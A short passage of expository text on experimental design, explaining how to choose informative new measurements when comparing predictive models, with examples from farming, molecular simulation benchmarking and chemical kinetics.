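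When a model has several inputs, the most informative condition to measure may be a new combination inside the measured ranges. For Keevers's farmer, it would be a mix of light and fertiliser that no plot has had. Held-out tests can also show where to measure next. *How far does a random forest generalize from a 54-run LAMMPS+SPICA benchmark?* (2026) modelled how a molecular simulation program performs on different computer settings, leaving out one setting at a time. The predictions failed at hardware boundaries, such as the step from one machine to several. The paper treats knowing where predictions fail as more useful for planning measurements than a single accuracy figure.

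The chemist should write down each model's prediction before taking the new measurement, so that the measurement tests the models before it joins the training data. D(x) compares only the models on the list, so the result may disagree with all of them. In that case the reaction probably involves a mechanism that none of them includes, and the next measurements should go between 350 K and the new temperature, to find where the data start to deviate from the models.
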